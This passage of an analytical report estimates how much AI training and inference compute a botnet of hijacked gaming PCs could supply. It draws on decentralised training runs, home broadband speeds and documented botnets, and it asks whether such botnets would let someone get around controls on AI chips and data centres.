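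Pluralis then opened its training to the public. Pluralis says its first run, Node0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Spheron's *Pluralis Node0-7.5B* lists a minimum of 16 GB of VRAM, a memory requirement that about a fifth of gaming PCs would have met. But the run covered only 36.6 billion tokens, or about five per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is 20 per parameter.

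The next run produced a more fully trained model. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, Pluralis and its contributors trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, 63% of the output of an ordinary H100 cluster per unit of peak computing power. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model's error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also lists a 13-billion-parameter run from September 2026, but that run was a test of the system and covered only 62.4 billion tokens.

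BlockTrain avoids most of the traffic between layers by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so a machine can train its block without waiting for the others. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) trained a text model of about 40 million parameters this way and came close to the results of ordinary training. They also trained a somewhat larger version across three internet-connected hosts, all using data-centre hardware (two with A100s and one with a GH200).

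BlockTrain is a promising idea, but so far its scale is very small and its memory saving is smaller than claimed. Toth and Oprisa put the training state at 0.2 GB for one block and 100 GB for the whole model, but three blocks of 0.2 GB add up to only 0.6 GB. They also ran a 75.8-billion-parameter model across the three hosts, but its parameters were random, so the run tested speed and memory, not the quality of the answers.

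### Whether home machines did the work

Of these projects, only Petals and Pluralis's public runs used home machines, and for training the evidence is mixed. Pluralis says its runs combine consumer GPUs at home with cloud machines and rented ones. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues describe 330 contributed machines, 55% of them with an RTX 4090 or 5090. But the median machine had 504 GB of system RAM, far more than a gaming PC can usually hold, so at least half were probably servers or professional workstations, even if many had gaming cards.

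Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Its machines ran the first and last parts of the model, and these machines accounted for 30% of the pool's peak computing power. It also ran four machines in each of the five middle parts. Only about 60 contributed machines took part at a time. The whole pool had the peak speed of about 40 H100s.

Few hijacked PCs would have qualified for that run. Each machine needed 24 GB of VRAM, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. In a botnet of 75,000 gaming PCs, about 1,700 would have enough VRAM, and at 14% availability about 240 would be available at any moment. Most of these would probably have too little ordinary memory, which held the optimiser's data.

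Joining also took too long. A new machine usually had to spend 500 training steps catching up before its work changed the model. At about 50 seconds per step, catching up took about seven hours, but a desktop gaming PC might be free for only four hours a day. Another design could shorten the wait, but the machine would still have to download its part of the model and catch up after every absence.

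Small cards are more useful for training when each can hold a complete small model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which consumer Macs generate practice answers and send them to a central trainer, which improves the model and sends back new parameters. The Macs don't need data from one another, so the others keep working if one disconnects. In the test, the model's success rate on new problems rose from 29% to 63%. An 8 GB gaming card has enough memory to generate these answers with a small model, but the training has to happen on a larger machine.

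## What a home internet connection allows

Hijacked gaming PCs that trained a model together would have to exchange data over home internet connections, which are far slower than the links in a data centre. Neighbouring H100s exchange 900 GB per second, 450 GB in each direction, and links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham and colleagues. Internet providers quote speeds in megabits per second (Mbps), and a byte is 8 bits, so a 20 Mbps connection carries 2.5 megabytes per second.

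### Home speeds

Ookla, which runs the Speedtest website, measured median speeds of 316 Mbps for downloads and 68 Mbps for uploads on fixed US connections in early 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* gives 92 Mbps down and 39 Mbps up for desktop computers worldwide. Part of the gap comes from how the two services measure, since SpeedOf.Me's figures for the US alone, 143.5 Mbps down and 38.5 Mbps up, are about half of Ookla's.

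Many homes have slower connections. ISPreview reports that SpeedOf.Me's global average upload speed, which includes phones, is 19.9 Mbps. Ookla's *UK Broadband Network Performance Report H1 2026* shows median uploads of 70 Mbps for BT's fibre customers but only 19 Mbps for TalkTalk's. Home internet over the mobile network also slows at busy hours, according to another post on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. When machines have to wait for each other, the slow connections matter more than the median one, so 20 Mbps is a fair speed for a worked example.

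Upload is the tighter limit because cable, DSL and mobile plans give most of their capacity to downloads. In joint training, each machine has to send its own corrections as well as receive the result. The imbalance is shrinking, at least in the US, where the median upload speed tripled between early 2022 and early 2026 while the median download speed rose by 76%.

### Why ordinary training is impossible

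In the simplest kind of joint training, every machine shares one correction per parameter after each step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each:

10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 GB = 160,000 megabits

160,000 megabits ÷ 20 Mbps = 8,000 seconds, or 2 hours 13 minutes

| Connection | Speed in one direction | Time to send 20 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring H100s | 450 GB per second | 0.04 seconds |
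| Servers in one data centre | about 50 GB per second | 0.4 seconds |
| Median US home upload (Ookla) | 68 Mbps | 39 minutes |
| Median desktop upload worldwide (SpeedOf.Me) | 39 Mbps | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Slow home upload | 20 Mbps | 2 hours 13 minutes |

A training run takes tens of thousands of steps; Pluralis-8B, slightly smaller than the model in the example, took 60,000. At 2 hours 13 minutes each, 60,000 uploads would take 15 years, and even the median US connection would need more than four. The usual way of averaging corrections across machines would double these times, because each machine sends about twice the size of the update. Epoch AI did the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, assuming a 60 Mbps upload speed, and got about 5,000 years.

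Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, hardly matters when an upload takes two hours. SpeedOf.Me's median for desktops is 35 milliseconds, which is thousands of times the delay in a data centre but a tiny fraction of the upload time. Latency matters much more when the machines split one model between them.

Data caps could also be an obstacle. A PC that uploads at 20 Mbps for four hours a day sends 36 GB a day, or about 1.1 terabytes a month. Some US cable plans have had monthly limits only slightly above that, and the household's streaming and game downloads count towards the same limit.

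### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Low-communication training gets around the problem by letting machines work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every machine starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
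2. Each machine trains its copy alone for a set number of ordinary steps, called inner steps.
3. Each machine subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result shows how far, and in which direction, its copy has moved.
4. The machines exchange these differences and average them.
5. They all apply the average to the model they started with. This is the outer update, and it gives every machine the same model for the next round.

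Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and three machines move it to 0.46, 0.48 and 0.41. They lowered it by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.09, an average of 0.05, so the simplest outer update sets the parameter to 0.45. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which speeds up learning.

The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues could run up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That cuts the traffic 500-fold, and Kryś and colleagues give the same factor for the best of these methods.

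Developers can also compress the differences, by quantising them or by sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both methods lose information, so a machine normally records what was lost and adds it to the next round, a technique called error feedback.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually strong combination of compression methods. Each machine divides its differences into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Sending all the differences as 32-bit numbers would take 146 times as much data. However, the machines exchange differences every 30 steps instead of every 500.

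The table applies these methods to the 10-billion-parameter model, again with a 20 Mbps upload and 60,000 steps:

| Method | Data per upload | Time per upload | Uploading over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 20 GB | 2 hours 13 minutes | 15 years |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 20 GB | 2 hours 13 minutes | 11 days |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 5 GB | 33 minutes | 3 days |
| Every 30 steps, Covenant-72B's compression | 0.27 GB | 1 minute 49 seconds | 2.5 days |

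Some methods hide even this time by sending data while training continues. Streaming DiLoCo, for example, sends different parts of the model in turn. Pluralis-8B used a related method. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same layers averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

A home connection could carry the updates of a 10-billion-parameter model, but a gaming PC could not train it with DiLoCo, which requires every machine to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, that copy takes 160 GB of memory. A graphics card with 12 GB can train at most 750 million parameters.

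For a model that small, the connection is no longer the main problem. Its 16-bit update is 1.5 GB, which takes ten minutes to upload at 20 Mbps. An RTX 5070 running at 40% of its peak would process about 5,500 tokens per second. At 65,536 tokens per step, 500 steps would take about 100 minutes, ten times as long as the upload.

### The largest runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 project by the company Prime Intellect, was the first well-known model of this size trained over the internet. Its machines trained separately for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent 8.3 minutes on average exchanging 8-bit updates. Two larger runs followed, along with Pluralis-8B, which splits the model between machines.

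| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Machines | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Machines of approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least eight B200s | 67.1% |
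| Pluralis-8B, June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 contributed machines at once, plus Pluralis's own | – |

The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues ran the tests themselves, and the version of Consilience they tested scored no better than chance.

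Covenant-72B is the strongest of the four. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% on the same test. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. INTELLECT-1 was further behind. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of computation at around the same time.

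In April 2026, the network that hosted Covenant-72B was planning to train a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

None of these runs shows that ordinary home PCs are enough. INTELLECT-1 used H100s, and Covenant-72B used B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia data-centre chip. Both used data-centre chips because training requires so much memory. Training state for 72 billion parameters takes about 1.15 terabytes, which fits on a server with eight B200s but would fill 96 gaming cards with 12 GB each. Consilience's 40 billion parameters need 640 GB, as much as eight H100s have.

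The participants who trained Covenant-72B probably also had faster connections than the published limits suggest. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, with each participant's connection limited to 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading 19 other updates at 500 Mbps would take another ten minutes. The 70-second figure fits much better if the limits applied to each GPU, which would give an eight-GPU server 880 Mbps up and 4,000 Mbps down.

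On a home connection, a participant would need 13 minutes to upload the same 2 GB at 20 Mbps and 54 minutes to download the other participants' updates at 92 Mbps. Covenant-72B's machines spent only 20 minutes computing in each round.

Pluralis-8B comes closest to a test of gaming hardware, but its contributors had fast internet, with a median download speed of 703 Mbps, more than twice the US median. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a contributor might have to send and receive 113 to 186 Mbps at worst, which is faster than a typical US home can upload. In their tests with simulated connections, averaging rounds failed more often at 50 and 100 Mbps than at 200. During the real run, fast cards with slow connections spent 1.5 to 1.9 times as long waiting for data as computing.

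News stories sometimes use "decentralised training" to mean one company linking its own data centres. Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Such companies can lease or build dedicated fibre between their sites, so their results are a poor guide to what home broadband allows.

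Scattered machines are better suited to generating practice answers, as the Macs did in Pluralis's test. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines to try to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that did the training. At 16 bits per parameter, however, a model of that size takes 64 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Kryś and colleagues cite a later test in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though the cause may be unrelated to where the machines were.

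### Why more machines help less and less

The runs that trained complete copies of a model had few participants, partly because each extra copy in DiLoCo reduces the benefit of the others. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that going from one copy to eight loses as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, so eight machines do the useful work of about five.

If each further eightfold increase in the number of machines brought the same loss of efficiency, 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a data centre for the same result, so they would do the work of about 1,700 machines in a data centre. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it extends far beyond the starting figure, which covers only eight copies.

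Many machines training a small model together also get through its training text quickly. At the rule-of-thumb 20 tokens per parameter, a 750-million-parameter model needs 15 billion tokens. A hundred PCs processing 65,536 tokens each per step would finish in about 2,300 steps, so if they exchanged every 500 steps, they would do so only four times. Ten thousand PCs would finish in 23 steps, before the first exchange. Developers often train small models on much more text than this, and the PCs could take smaller steps or exchange more often. Even so, thousands of copies are far more than a model of this size can use well.

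The traffic can also grow with the number of machines. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training downloaded everyone else's update. With 1,000 machines and the 10-billion-parameter model, each machine would have to download 273 GB per round, which would take more than six hours at 92 Mbps. A central server could average the updates and send back one result, but it would then have to handle all the traffic.

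Alternatively, each machine can exchange updates with only a few others, a method known as gossip. *SPICE* (November 2026) found that when bandwidth is tight, sending fewer numbers to more machines trains a better model than sending more numbers to fewer machines. Its method also limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew, which is progress on the dilution problem. However, part of the work used a French supercomputer rather than home PCs, and every machine still needs a whole copy of the model.

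### Slow, missing and faulty machines

Gaming PCs also differ far more than the chips in a data centre. An RTX 4090 has more than six times the peak speed of a laptop RTX 4060. If both had to finish the same 500 steps before an exchange, the RTX 4090 would be idle about 85% of the time. Covenant-72B's participants avoided this by computing for a fixed 20 minutes, and their hardware was similar anyway. Pluralis sent more work to faster machines. In its tests on a smaller model, training worked with machines that differed tenfold in speed.

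Missing machines did more damage. In the same tests, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, although it recovered when Pluralis removed the machines that kept failing. In simulations of BlockTrain, Toth and Oprisa found that quality fell sharply when participation dropped below about 60%.

Hijacked PCs could easily fall below both thresholds. If each PC were free for two hours at a time on average and equally likely to leave at any moment, only 43% of those that started a 100-minute round would finish it. Shorter rounds would keep more of them but require more uploading.

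Data centres have failures too, but far fewer. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If the same number of hijacked PCs were each free for two hours at a time, about two would drop out every second.

A machine that stays online may still return wrong results. Some gamers run their graphics cards faster than the manufacturer intended, which can cause occasional calculation errors. In a game, such an error may change only one pixel, but in training it can spread to every copy of the model when the machines' results are averaged. Someone could also send false updates on purpose. Security researchers sometimes run infected machines to study a botnet, so its operator couldn't trust every result.

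Open training projects put a good deal of effort into checking participants' updates. In Covenant-72B, a checking program tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they improved the model. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helped expose copied work. It scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round and 17 were accepted, partly because the project kept spares and capped the number accepted at 20. Checking thousands of small contributions this way would take much more computing.

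### Whether internet training can catch up

Epoch AI concluded in a December 2025 analysis that training at the scale of the best models is probably feasible over the internet, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest decentralised runs at that point had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4.

Epoch AI found that the compute used by the largest decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will. Covenant-72B, announced three months after the analysis, was no larger than the top of the range of sizes Epoch AI had already given.

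To estimate how far such projects could grow, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home. At its peak speed, that network could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. This estimate is too high for a pool of small machines because it counts every operation as useful for AI training and ignores the efficiency lost by adding copies of the model. Applying Epoch AI's own extrapolation to Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs would reduce the total about twelvefold, to less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's higher estimate is based on the Bitcoin network's roughly $30 billion of equipment, which people bought specifically for mining, so it isn't a guide to what gaming PCs could supply.

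Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* makes a more optimistic case, arguing that no basic technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training AI models together and that further research can deal with slow connections. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this being true, but its later runs support part of the argument. The paper assumes that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre, but the median US home upload is nearly 6,000 times slower than a 50 GB per second link between servers.

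The two organisations mostly agree about the technology, so Pluralis's argument doesn't answer Epoch AI's doubt about supply. The Pluralis-8B run, which was open to anyone with suitable hardware, gives some evidence about supply. Over about five weeks, 612 applicants, counted by IP address, tried to join. Pluralis admitted only 208, mostly because it allowed just 60 contributors at a time. Even if all 612 had taken part at once, they would have been a tiny pool compared with a data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

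## An estimate of the usable total

A very successful botnet today might control 75,000 gaming cards. Under mid-range assumptions, these would supply 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s of effective compute for work that can be split into independent tasks, as much as about 120 H100s running nonstop at full speed. If the same PCs had to train one model together, they would do the work of about five H100s, and only on a model small enough to fit on each card. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mainly because nobody knows how many gaming PCs a botnet could control.

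### How much of its peak a gaming card reaches

Utilisation is the only factor in the formula that has no value yet. It can be high when a job has the whole machine to itself. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) trained language models at 16 bits on single gaming cards and reached 78–85% of peak on an RTX 5060 Ti and 59–81% on an RTX 4090. Utilisation was 65–75% with four RTX 4090s in one PC, so splitting the work between cards caused little loss. Chen reports about 73% for a cluster of RTX 5090s that used a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

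Other jobs reach lower utilisation. In *Asuka-FM* (2026), an RTX 4090 training an image generator reached 51% of its peak. It still finished each step in about half the time an A40, an older data-centre card, needed. Data-centre chips can have low utilisation too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for a training run on Nvidia's much faster B300s, or 18% after counting the slow periods after restarts.

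Most gaming PCs have too little system memory (RAM) to repeat the best of these results. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB card, but the job also needed about 54 GB of RAM, and the most common amount among Steam users is 16 GB. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB RTX 3090 at 30 teraFLOP/s, about 42% of the card's peak, but that machine had 251 GB of RAM.

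Generating text uses much less of a card's arithmetic. By the standard approximation in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), training takes three times as many operations as a forward pass alone. A forward pass therefore takes 2 operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. An RTX 5070 that serves one request at a time can produce at most 168 tokens per second:

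168 × 16 billion = 2.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 4% of its peak

Serving many requests at once uses more of a card's computing capacity. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an RTX 5090 with 64 simultaneous requests generated about 1,680 tokens per second. For a model of that size, this is 13% of the card's 16-bit peak, not counting the arithmetic for reading the prompts.

A hijacked card would lose more than a dedicated one to throttling, interruptions and repeating tasks to catch wrong answers. Halving a typical training figure of 60% to allow for these losses gives a middle value of 30%. Text generation suggests a low value of 10%. The high value, 60%, would require hijacked PCs to work as well as dedicated ones.

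### A range for every factor

The last column of the table shows the total when one factor takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values. With every factor at its middle value, the total is 119 H100-equivalents.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | 100 million | 150 million | 200 million | 80–160 |
| Reach | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 12–1,200 |
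| Share with a usable GPU | 40% | 75% | 90% | 64–140 |
| Peak per usable GPU, teraFLOP/s | 35 | 50 | 65 | 84–155 |
| Available hours | 5% | 14% | 30% | 43–260 |
| Utilisation | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40–240 |

Reach affects the total far more than any other factor. Its low value is Crackonosh's size if each infection had lasted only a week, and its high value is Conficker's share of the world's PCs. The middle value may be too high. Bitsight's *PROXY.AM Powered by Socks5Systemz Botnet* calls a daily average of 250,000 machines huge by today's standards. That is about 0.02% of Windows devices, and the same share of gaming cards would be 27,000. The botnet later shrank to around 120,000 machines.

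The next inputs are available hours and utilisation. The figure for hours is an educated guess based on Steam logins and old studies of volunteers' PCs. The utilisation measurements are good, but they come from dedicated machines, and the amount subtracted for hijacked PCs is a guess.

The estimate of the installed base is more reliable because shipments and Steam's user numbers give similar totals. The usable share is also fairly reliable for Steam's users, and it depends on how much memory a job needs. Of the systems surveyed, 75% have at least 8 GB of VRAM and 40% have at least 12 GB. But a botnet's victims may own weaker PCs than Steam's users do. Of the 250,000 machines Bitsight counted, 40,000 were in India and fewer than 5,000 were in the United States.

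The speed of 50 teraFLOP/s is higher than the average of 40 for all gaming cards because the usable share leaves out the slowest. If the quarter of cards with under 8 GB average 10 teraFLOP/s, the rest average:

(40 − 0.25 × 10) ÷ 0.75 = 50 teraFLOP/s

The operator can partly control this factor by choosing targets and jobs. The campaign that Microsoft (2026) described targeted people likely to own powerful cards, and a botnet made up only of 120-teraFLOP/s cards would have more than twice the compute per infection. According to Chen, Nvidia limits gaming cards to half speed when they keep sums in 32 bits, so a job that can use less precise sums could run up to twice as fast.

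Setting all six factors to their low values gives a total of a third of an H100-equivalent, and setting them all to their high values gives more than 10,000. Neither total is believable, because six separate errors would rarely all be in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 7 to 1,500 H100-equivalents is more realistic.

### Three sizes of botnet

Crackonosh is the largest documented infection of gamers that criminals used for mining. About 43,000 PCs infected at once would explain its earnings. If a botnet of that size did AI work on its graphics cards, it would supply:

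43,000 × 75% × 50 trillion FLOP/s × 14% × 30% = 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The botnet would match the computing power of 68 H100s, each performing 990 trillion FLOP per second. Over 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, it would do 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

A more recent campaign reached more gamers. Cyderes, a security company, traced password-stealing malware in pirated copies of games such as *Far Cry* and *FIFA*. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, about 400,000 copies contacted the criminals' tracking server, roughly 5,000 new ones a day. If each copy had kept a PC infected for 36 days, the average in the Dutch study, 180,000 PCs would have been infected at once, supplying about 290 H100-equivalents. But the number of real victims is unconfirmed, and a password stealer can finish in minutes, so 180,000 is probably too high.

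Conficker is still the best model for the largest Windows botnets. eWEEK's *Conficker* quotes a Symantec executive who put the botnet at nearly 6.5 million computers. About one Windows PC in nine has a gaming card today, so 6.5 million infected PCs would include some 700,000 of those cards. Applying Conficker's 0.5% share of all PCs to those with gaming cards gives 750,000, the number used here.

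Although 911 S5 had 19 million internet addresses, it was far smaller at any one time. In 2022 the University of Sherbrooke found just over 120,000 machines in the network, and Krebs on Security (2022) reported that more were in the United States than in any other country.

The third case counts every gaming card in the world. No botnet could control anywhere near that many, but the total gives an upper limit for the estimate.

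| Divisible work | Crackonosh's size | Conficker's share | Every gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected cards | 43,000 | 750,000 | 150 million |
| Usable cards | 32,000 | 560,000 | 113 million |
| Peak FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10^18 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| Effective FLOP/s | 6.8 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| H100-equivalents | 68 | 1,200 | 240,000 |
| FLOP in 30 days | 1.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^26 |

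The discounts for hours and utilisation leave only about 4% of the usable cards' peak computing power. It takes roughly 630 infected cards to supply one H100-equivalent.

H100s don't reach their peak in practice either, so the botnets would replace more of them than the table suggests. The Pluralis-8B run used about 22% of its pool's peak, which was 63% of what an ordinary H100 cluster would have managed. The H100 cluster would therefore have used about 35% of its peak. At that rate, the Crackonosh-sized botnet would do the work of about 200 H100s, and the Conficker-sized one would do the work of 3,400.

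For text generation, tokens are a more useful measure than FLOP. About 4,500 of the smaller botnet's usable cards would be working at any moment. If each matched an RTX 5070's limit of 1,500 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model, together they would produce nearly 7 million tokens per second. Fewer than 600 H100s could do the same. The botnet's real output would be much lower, because the average card is slower than an RTX 5070 and few cards would have a full queue of requests constantly.

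### What mining income says about the estimate

Crackonosh's earnings matched the output of about 5,000 ordinary PCs mining full time. They can't directly confirm the first scenario, since the figure of 43,000 infected PCs already depends on them. A fairer test starts from the 1,100 new devices a day that Avast found and the 36-day average infection in the Netherlands:

1,100 × 36 = 39,600 infected PCs

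If those PCs had mined for only 14% of the day, using 35% of the processor, they would have done the work of about 1,900 full-time machines, well under half the number implied by the income.

The most likely reason for the gap is that Crackonosh mined on processors. A program that uses a third of the processor can keep running while the owner browses or writes, but the owner soon notices one that uses the whole graphics card. If the PCs mined for a third of the day instead of 14%, the result would be about 4,600 full-time machines, close to the 5,000. Infections that Avast didn't see would also narrow the gap. These explanations don't justify raising the available hours for graphics cards.

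The ESEA case tests the formula directly on graphics cards, and the formula's estimate is too high. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint*, the company's hidden miner used gamers' GPUs only while the gamers were away from their computers, the idle time that the 14% is meant to measure. For 14,000 PCs, the formula predicts about 2,000 cards at work on average, but the coins mined matched the output of about 310.

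Part of that gap may exist because some of the PCs never mined, and part because Nvidia's cards were much worse at Bitcoin mining than AMD's at the time. But if the same shortfall applied to AI work, the Crackonosh-sized botnet would supply about 11 H100-equivalents instead of 68. The evidence is weak because it comes from one case that lasted less than three weeks. Still, it is the only real measurement of hijacked gaming cards in use, and it suggests that the middle estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

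### If the machines have to work together

The totals so far are based on each card working alone, so home internet speeds hardly affect them. The usable share already accounts for memory.

Training one model on many PCs is different. Even a 750-million-parameter model needs 12 GB on every card, which only 40% of systems have. Those cards are also faster, at perhaps 60 teraFLOP/s on average. For the Crackonosh-sized botnet:

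43,000 × 40% × 14% = 2,400 PCs online at once

About 43% of them, or 1,000, would stay to the end of a 100-minute round. Utilisation falls too, because the cards have to wait for updates. The 22% of the Pluralis-8B run is the best available measurement for training over the internet, and its contributors had unusually good machines and connections, so 20% is generous:

1,000 × 60 trillion × 20% = 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s

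Finally, using 1,000 copies cuts efficiency by a factor of 3.9, according to Epoch AI's extrapolation. That leaves 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or three H100-equivalents.

| Coupled work, small model | Crackonosh's size | Conficker's share | Every gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs that finish a round | 1,000 | 18,000 | 3.6 million |
| Loss from many copies | 3.9-fold | 6.8-fold | 19-fold |
| Effective FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
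| H100-equivalents | 3 | 32 | 2,300 |
| FLOP in 30 days | 8.3 × 10^21 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Share of the total for divisible work | 5% | 3% | 1% |

These figures are optimistic, especially in the last two columns, because so small a model can't make good use of thousands of copies. Training it on 15 billion tokens, the rule-of-thumb amount, takes:

6 × 750 million × 15 billion = 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP

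One RTX 4090 at 60% of its peak could do that in eight days. The Crackonosh-sized botnet would need six hours, if its PCs could be coordinated at all, but buying a graphics card would still be the better option for anyone who wanted such a model.

For a model with billions of parameters, the usable total is close to zero. The Pluralis-8B run required cards with 24 GB of memory. The Crackonosh-sized botnet would have about 140 of these online at a time and the Conficker-sized one about 2,400, but nearly all of them would be in PCs that didn't meet the run's other requirements.

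### The EU threshold and a large data centre

Two benchmarks help show the scale of the usable total. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI agreed to rent to Anthropic in 2026, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, it would deliver 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

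| | Time to do 10^25 FLOP, divisible work | Time to do 10^25 FLOP, coupled work |
|---|---|---|
| Crackonosh's size | 4.7 years | 99 years |
| Conficker's share | 98 days | 10 years |
| Every gaming card | 12 hours | 51 days |
| Colossus 1 | 27 hours | 27 hours |

The right-hand column is the relevant one because the threshold concerns training. Even its figures are only arithmetic, since a botnet that trained a 750-million-parameter model for 99 years would not end up with a larger model.

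Colossus 1 could do as much divisible work in 28 minutes as the Crackonosh-sized botnet could in a month. The Conficker-sized botnet would deliver about 1% of the data centre's output, and all the world's gaming cards together would deliver a little over twice as much. Colossus 1 is also no longer exceptionally large. According to Epoch AI, xAI is aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

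### Other estimates

Published estimates of similar quantities are much higher because they include capacity that a botnet could not use. AI Impacts estimated the total capacity of the world's GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) at 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21, and did not discount for reach, idle hours or utilisation. The peak of 6 × 10^21 for gaming cards alone lies within that range, even though AI Impacts also counted data-centre chips. Its estimate must predate most of the AI boom, because the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 add up to about 2 × 10^22.

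Even after discounts, Anderson's estimate for volunteer computing is hundreds of exaFLOP/s, compared with about one exaFLOP/s for the Conficker-sized botnet. His participation rate of 5–10% is at least ten times Conficker's share of the world's PCs.

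## Whether hijacked gaming PCs are a gap in controls on AI computing power

Governments control AI computing power mainly by restricting who can buy advanced chips and by watching large data centres. A botnet of gaming PCs avoids both the purchase and the data centre, so in theory it is a way around the controls. For it to matter in practice, four things have to be true:

1. Consumer cards escape the controls placed on AI chips.
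2. Malware can gather enough of them.
3. The botnet can do work that the controls are meant to catch.
4. Someone would choose a botnet over easier ways of getting computing power.

Consumer cards are mostly outside the controls, which supports the argument that hijacked gaming PCs are a gap. The argument is weaker on how much computing power these PCs could supply and what kind of work they could do. It is weakest on motive, because almost everyone who might want a botnet's computing power has a cheaper or better source.

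### How export rules treat gaming cards

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The RTX 5090 does 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity:

1,676 × 4 = 6,704 TPP

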